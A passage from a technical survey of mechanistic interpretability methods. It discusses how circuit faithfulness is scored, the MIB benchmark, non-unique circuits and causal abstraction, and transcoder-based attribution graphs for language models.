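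The score can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that oppose the right answer. If a circuit without the Negative Name Movers reached a logit difference of 5.0, it would score 1.35. A circuit that keeps opposing components but loses the supporting ones can do worse than the fully corrupted model and score below 0. A logit difference of −1.2, for example, would give a score of −0.2.

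Errors can also cancel in the average. A circuit that scores 1.5 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half averages a perfect 1, even though it matches the model on none of them. Khadka uses a stricter score, which divides the circuit's KL divergence from the model by the fully corrupted model's divergence and subtracts the result from 1. This score can't exceed 1, because a circuit that is too confident in the right answer also diverges from the model.

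Either score is a much narrower test than the name suggests, because it covers only one kind of change to the model, corrupting everything outside the circuit.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria for the IOI circuit. A circuit is complete if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

A good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete or minimal. In the OR lamp, which lights when either switch is on, a circuit containing only switch A keeps the lamp lit and scores 1, but it is incomplete because it leaves out switch B. If A is turned off in both the circuit and the full lamp, the circuit goes dark while the full lamp stays lit. Minimality is also hard to test when either switch is enough to light the lamp. In a circuit with both switches, turning off either one alone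 changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant until the other is off. A thorough test therefore has to try combinations of parts, and a circuit of 26 heads has too many combinations to try them all.

In GPT-2 small, the Backup Name Movers correspond to switch B. An explanation without them could account for normal runs but would wrongly predict the effect of disabling the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit was clearly better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but that it failed the most demanding of their tests.

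### Choices that change the score

Later work examined the tests themselves. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied how much the choice of ablation changes circuit scores, Shi and colleagues proposed formal hypothesis tests for circuits, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for inputs on which the IOI circuit fails.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to account for the model's preference for the right name over a random name, which is only part of what the model does. The corrupted prompt also sets the zero point of the scale. If the model's logit difference on the clean prompt is 3.6 and the circuit's is 3.0, the circuit scores 0.83 when unrelated names bring the fully corrupted model to 0, but 0.92 when swapped names bring it to −3.6.

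Researchers can't check a circuit they find in a real transformer against the correct one, because there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for such a model (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026). They can instead train a model to have a known circuit, but this often fails. Only 8 of that study's 30 candidate models passed a check on whether the training had worked.

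### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created MIB to compare methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and the benchmark summarises their faithfulness scores in two ways:

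$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower when they match the model more closely, and 0 is perfect. The results below, for IOI in two of the models, come from Mueller and colleagues and from the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues ran on the benchmark:

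| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CPR | Qwen2.5-0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Average of four methods, one a learned mask | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |

Exact patching did well on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen2.5. In a model that the benchmark's creators had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than chance, scoring 0.28 where 1 is perfect and random edge scores got 0.44. The best EAP-IG variant got 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done badly because they used fewer prompts for it, since it is slow, or because it ignores interactions between edges.

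The scores in the two columns for each model can't come from the same circuits, because if the average faithfulness score is 1.85, the average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85, not 0.03. The best CPR and the best CMD come from different selections of edges, so a method can lead on both even if no single set of its circuits does.

Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it penalises methods for finding components with a negative effect. Ranking by absolute value adds such components early, which lowers the circuit's performance. But a small circuit dominated by these components does behave differently from the model, so the objection applies better to ranking by absolute value than to measuring that difference.

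A more basic problem with CPR is that it rewards circuits for outperforming the model. A circuit that copied the model exactly at every size would get a CPR of only 1. In September 2026, the edge version of MAttr was first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This is a large advance in finding edges that together raise the right answer's score, as MAttr's training encourages. But a circuit with several times the model's preference for the right answer does not reproduce the model.

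In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested this on MAttr's published circuits, which consist of whole components. Most of MAttr's lead in CPR over their own method, JuntaLearner, came from scores above 1. MAttr's CMD averages about 0.92 across the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. In the original benchmark, random edge circuits had a CMD of around 0.7, and EAP-IG's scored between 0 and 0.22.

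Both summaries also give most weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the total, and those with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of it. Even a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the score must reach 1 when the circuit contains everything. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave small circuits more weight and no credit for scores above 1, MAttr ranked above JuntaLearner on this benchmark, because MAttr's circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. MAttr therefore finds small circuits that can do the task, but its larger circuits overshoot the model.

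### Circuits from mixed datasets

A circuit that matches the model on average may still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by deliberately mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which each prompt lists several objects with the boxes they are in, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the circuit faithfulness score on new prompts:

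| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on the mixed dataset did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. A researcher who had only the mixed dataset would see one circuit with good scores and no sign that it combined two.

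The same thing could happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item involved. They tested whether the circuit found for one variant did about as well on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 comparisons, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

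One-way transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. A harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and more, as seemed to happen when a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two. The seven failures in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. The overlap between circuits is weaker evidence, because the median share of common edges was similar for pairs that failed both ways (0.45) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). In other models, Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of only 0.56 when they kept the task the same and resampled the prompts.

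Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They scored every edge on each prompt separately, clustered prompts with similar scores and found a circuit for each cluster. The clusters completely separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed both ways, at least 87% of the prompts fell in clusters dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, different circuits then clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The method can help identify where a dataset may contain several mechanisms, but researchers still have to test whether it does.

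### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A high circuit faithfulness score is evidence that a circuit is sufficient, meaning that on prompts like those tested, it produces roughly the model's average preference while everything else is corrupted. The score doesn't show that the intact model needs the circuit. To test that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupt the circuit and leave the rest alone. Their measure, kill, is the resulting loss divided by the loss from corrupting all the candidate components.

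If the circuit and the rest of the model contributed independently, kill would equal the faithfulness score. A one-switch circuit has a faithfulness score of 1 and a kill of 0 in the OR lamp, and a faithfulness score of 0 and a kill of 1 in the AND lamp. Kill also exceeds the faithfulness score for the IOI circuit's 26 heads. In the group experiment described earlier, corrupting them caused a drop of 4.75, corrupting the other 118 heads caused a drop of 1.44, and corrupting all 144 caused a drop of 3.68. The faithfulness score is therefore (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61, and kill is 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29. The difference, 0.68, is the size of the interaction between the circuit and the rest as a share of the total effect.

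Khadka's circuits passed a removal test of this kind, since corrupting them left almost none of the behaviour. But removing a circuit can also destroy a behaviour by damaging machinery that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task, and call the result net. They compared methods for choosing attention heads on five tasks in three models, giving more weight to small circuits and no extra credit for scores above 1:

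| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact noising of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The first three methods are almost tied on faithfulness but differ on the other measures, partly because they are trained differently. MAttr is trained to preserve the answer when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, while JuntaLearner is trained to destroy the answer by corrupting the circuit. JuntaLearner starts with large sets of heads, to capture the joint effect of heads and their backups, and then narrows them down. On average, this did only slightly better than exact noising of single heads, but on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

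Testing a circuit only by removing it is not enough either, as the results for EAP-IG show. On a small Qwen model, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill in four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. Many of the same heads ranked near the top for several tasks, so removing them damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the one they were supposed to explain.

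## Why different circuits can pass the same tests

Even if a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour and removing it destroys that behaviour, other circuits may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data can determine its value. If an experiment measures only the sum of two numbers, for example, neither number is identifiable, however much data is collected. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if the tests researchers use rule out every incompatible alternative. Two explanations are incompatible if they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

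### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could enumerate candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

They tested two strategies for explaining a network. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit and then works out what its parts compute. "What-then-where" starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for activations that behave like its variables.

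For where-then-what, they ran every possible subgraph as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the activations. This gave 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 536 per circuit. One neuron can have two labels because the label depends on which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5.

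For what-then-where, they tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

The 85 circuits may include near-duplicates, because adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, but choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. The number fell when one network had to compute several gates at once, perhaps because less of the network was unused. We therefore can't infer from these counts how many explanations a language model would have, since it is much larger but also has far more to do.

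### When a network implements an algorithm

What-then-where relies on a formal account called causal abstraction. Under this account, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

Suppose an algorithm receives two pairs of numbers and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. It first computes a variable $L$, which is true if the left pair matches. For the input (5, 5), (2, 3), $L$ is true and the right pair doesn't match, so the answer is "no". For the input (1, 4), (6, 6), $L$ is false. Putting this value of $L$ into the first computation changes the answer to "yes", because the algorithm now treats both pairs as not matching. If a network implements this algorithm, copying the activations that represent $L$ from the second run into the first should change the network's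 answer in the same way. This test, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests where the network gives the predicted answer.

A network may spread $L$ over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates. They replace some of those coordinates with their values from the source input and convert the result back:

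$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h),\,\phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

DAS, the method that learns which direction to patch, uses a linear map here. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this freedom makes the definition almost empty, because any algorithm that solves the task passes every interchange intervention built from real inputs, given a suitable $\phi$. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task and is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Each layer must also keep enough information to distinguish any two inputs, and some activation of each layer must lead to each possible answer. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so $\phi$ can compute any variable of the algorithm and place it in the coordinates that will be swapped. After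 the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can map the result to an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the algorithm can pass because $\phi$ performs the computation that the test is supposed to detect in the network.

Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. For IOI, they tested an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. With a small invertible neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

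One response is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction where there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly, but they cite evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task.

Requiring the map to generalise seems a better restriction, because it assumes nothing about how the model encodes information. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. An algorithm about the order of names should work for any names, so this suggests that the map had memorised cases. New prompts with familiar names did not expose the problem, so the test has to change something the algorithm does not depend on. An untrained copy of the model is also a useful control, since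 a map that succeeds there can't show what the model learned.

### Swapping circuits between conditions

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and swap them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC, an edge-pruning algorithm, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The rule is the same for all words, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. For each model, they extracted three circuits from fresh samples in each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition.

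In four of the five models, the circuits for rarer words were larger, and in all five, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. To test whether these differences reflected specialisation, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. Edges specialised for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words, but the added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Around 90% of the added edges also appeared in only one of the three extractions for their condition, so they were mostly an accident of sampling.

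The researchers concluded that the circuits differ in structure but carry out the same computation. They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models this changed the answer as reliably as swapping within a band. But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the gap was reversed in four of the five models. The evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words is therefore stronger than the evidence that one extracted circuit can always replace another.

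A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or look up an answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and ablating the feed-forward layers there damaged only the memorised answers. The researchers then ran the same analysis on these six models:

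| | Edge overlap, same condition | Edge overlap, different conditions | Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, relative to their own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, largest Pythia model | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Two rules, small transformers | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The analysis can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might still miss a subtler division of labour in a model that nobody designed to have one.

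### Keeping edges or keeping components

Different circuits can pass the same test if the test also keeps edges outside the circuit. An edge-level evaluation keeps clean activations only on the selected edges, while a source-level evaluation keeps them on every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has edges to 100 later inputs and the circuit includes one of them, the source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

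*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two evaluations on the edges that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, these edges alone scored about 12% accuracy in the edge-level test and 85 percentage points higher in the source-level test. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The 85-point gap is an extreme case, since the complete circuits in the largest model already scored 88% at edge level, which left little room for improvement. But it shows that a source-level score can make a set of edges look like a nearly complete explanation when most of the computation happens along edges outside it.

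### Searching for a second circuit

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find one circuit in GPT-2 small, then trained another with an added penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. For IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Each circuit still chose the right name on every prompt with all edges outside it set to zero.

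The two circuits are not necessarily independent mechanisms in GPT-2 small. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the second circuit needs some of the 96 shared edges, or it is disrupted by the thousands of edges outside both circuits, which are switched off when a circuit is tested alone.

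Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why such circuits exist. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. Forty edges have about a trillion subsets, and their totals fall within a limited range, so many different subsets must have almost the same total. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, those small differences don't change the prediction. The theorem guarantees several faithful circuits with little overlap, but only where the edges' contributions are approximately additive. Interactions between edges make this assumption doubtful for a whole model. Also, a subset that happens to reach the right total need not be a mechanism in any useful sense.

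In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Those 11 edges scored over 90% by themselves, which suggests that the searches had found something in common, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7%. They carry the input through the first feed-forward layer to the value of L10H7, and then to the output. L10H7 is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to, so its role here is surprising. One possible explanation is that its query and key receive no input in this circuit, which would make it attend equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the right answer through a shortcut, without the S-Inhibition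 heads that direct attention in the intact model.

In the intact model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or above, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the IOI circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52%, and new searches that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They could still find accurate circuits without these edges by splitting the prompts according to whether the right name came first or second, and they concluded that no component is indispensable. However, the split puts the right name in the same place throughout each group, so a circuit could score well by, for example, copying the first name without identifying the indirect object.

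### Every subset of twelve neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires, using groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each.

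He gave three small models questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba". This usually made the model prefer the answer to the first step, and 12 random neurons never did:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Neurons in the smallest sufficient subset | Questions where two non-overlapping subsets each sufficed |
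|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 in logit difference, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. For example, if each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1, any five neurons reverse a lead of 4, and the group contains two separate sets of five. Reversing a lead of 6 takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, with an overall scaling, explained most of the variation between subsets. Two sufficient subsets may therefore be different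 portions of one combined effect rather than two mechanisms.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass several common checks and still have little to do with the content of a question. In a smaller Qwen model, zeroing 12 neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions, the lead hardly changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

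### One circuit or a shared core

Chen and colleagues conclude that each discovered circuit is one of many valid realisations, so nobody should call it the mechanism for a task. The results on word frequency support treating what the circuits share as the finding, even though the individual circuits vary. In the four larger Pythia models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended to the answer as induction heads do belonged to the structure shared by all five conditions.

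The two studies differ partly because they had different aims. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap to find out how different two circuits could be, while the Pythia researchers repeated the same search on new samples. The standard of success also matters, because fewer circuits can reproduce the model's whole output distribution than can score the right name above the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues trained masks only to score the right name higher, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06. When the masks had to match the whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 0.34.

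This favours reporting the shared core, but the core also depends on researchers' choices. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, so defining the core strictly as those edges would have left out most of what the circuits need. The core can also depend on the search method. In the same Pythia models, circuits found by ACDC and by EAP-IG, which ranks edges by gradients, had overlaps of only 0.28 to 0.60. The evidence rules out claiming that a particular list of edges is the only mechanism, or inferring that there are two mechanisms just because two lists differ. A claim about what the circuits share can still be sound if it holds when researchers change the prompts, the search method and the type of ablation.

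How much uniqueness matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may likewise accept several explanations, but a claim to have found how the model computes its answer needs more evidence.

### Certifying a circuit against changes in the prompts

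Small changes to the set of prompts can change the circuit that a search finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this narrower problem with a method that deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs an existing search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method keeps only the edges or neurons that appear in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs.

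This gives a guarantee because a changed prompt can affect a run only if the run includes it. After $r$ changes, the probability that a run omits all the affected prompts is $p^r$, so an edge's share of the votes can fall by at most $1-p^r$. It keeps a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, which gives

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, the guarantee covers one added, deleted or replaced prompt. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but each run uses only about 1% of the prompts, so the method needs a large dataset. The method estimates the vote shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

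Anani and colleagues applied this to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. For IOI, the most accurate ordinary circuit used 30% of the edges and the certified one used 13%, both with 100% accuracy. For the task of giving a war an end year later than its start year, the ordinary circuit used 4% and the certified one 1%. On a harder version of IOI with prompts unlike those used in the search, the certified circuit scored 91% and the ordinary one 85%, at almost the same size. Discarding edges whose inclusion depends on the sample seems to remove parts that the behaviour does not need.

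The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not changes to the search method, its settings or the type of ablation. It also does not rule out other circuits that would pass the same tests. In the OR lamp example, ACDC keeps whichever switch it tests last. If the testing order never changes, certification would confirm that switch in every run, although the other switch lights the lamp just as well.

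## Learned features and the models that stand in for the original

Some problems with circuits may come from using attention heads, feed-forward layers and neurons as the parts. If hundreds of neurons jointly perform one function, that function can't be identified from any single neuron's score. Many researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to find better units, called features, and build circuits from those. Features can be easier to name than neurons, and the connections between them can be simpler to calculate. But features belong to the auxiliary network, so an explanation based on them may not describe the original model.

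### Superposition

Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension.

Suppose a network stores the strengths of features A and B as the single number $h=A-B$. A later layer reads A as $h$ if $h$ is positive and as 0 otherwise, and reads B from $-h$ in the same way. When only A is active, with strength 1, $h$ is 1 and the layer correctly reads 1 for A and 0 for B. When both have strength 1, $h$ is 0 and the layer misses both. The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active, so that they seldom coincide. As the features become rarer, a nonlinear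 readout like this one recovers almost all of the variance of both, while any linear readout misses at least half.

Under superposition, the credit a neuron gets for an output mixes contributions from different concepts, and ablating the neuron disturbs all of them. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, features along the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Neurons are the wrong parts in this case too, but only because the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

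### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $h$, computes a long list of feature activations $z$, and reconstructs $h$ from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on active features, so the autoencoder learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Transcoders have the same structure and a similar objective, but a different target:

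| | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector | The same vector |
| Transcoder | The input of a feed-forward layer | The output of that layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The outputs of all feed-forward layers, using features from the same layer and earlier ones |

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these objectives do not reward directions that a person can understand. Researchers name the features afterwards, usually from the texts that activate them most, and a name can fit those texts while capturing only something correlated with what the feature does. Good scores are not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely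 moved from their random starting values.

Autoencoder features describe what an activation contains, but not how the next feed-forward layer transforms it. Each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes that transformation hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder approximates the whole feed-forward layer, so researchers can trace connections between its features without following individual neurons.

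Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, because models often repeat or amplify the same feature over several layers, and a separate dictionary for each layer would list it many times. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output of feed-forward layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

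and training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s output vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

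### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt lead to the model's output. Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt, save its activations, and put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers.
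2. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factors at their values from this run.
3. At each layer and position, add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. This constant vector is an error node.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node adds to the input of every later feature and to the logits.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

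With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. To find $w_{s\to t}$, the researcher takes the vectors that $s$ writes, passes them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and measures how strongly the result points in the direction that $t$ reads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to an "Austin" feature is 1.5, it adds 3 to that feature's input. Apart from constants, all such contributions add up to the input exactly.

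Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled values, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

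Taking absolute values gives cancelling contributions a large share of the influence. If three features add 10, −10 and 1 to another feature's input, the first two get 10/21 of the influence each and the third gets 1/21, although the total is 1. Researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles, such as all those for "Texas". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

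### Error nodes and the exact match

On the prompt it was built for, the model with the transcoder and error nodes reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, but it would do so with any transcoder. If a feed-forward layer outputs 5 and the transcoder reconstructs 3, the error node supplies the other 2. If a useless transcoder always produced 0, the error node would supply all 5, and the match would still be exact. The graph can't show where that 5 came from, because error nodes have no incoming connections.

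Without error nodes, the replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors that seem tolerable at one layer can compound across layers and change the answer.

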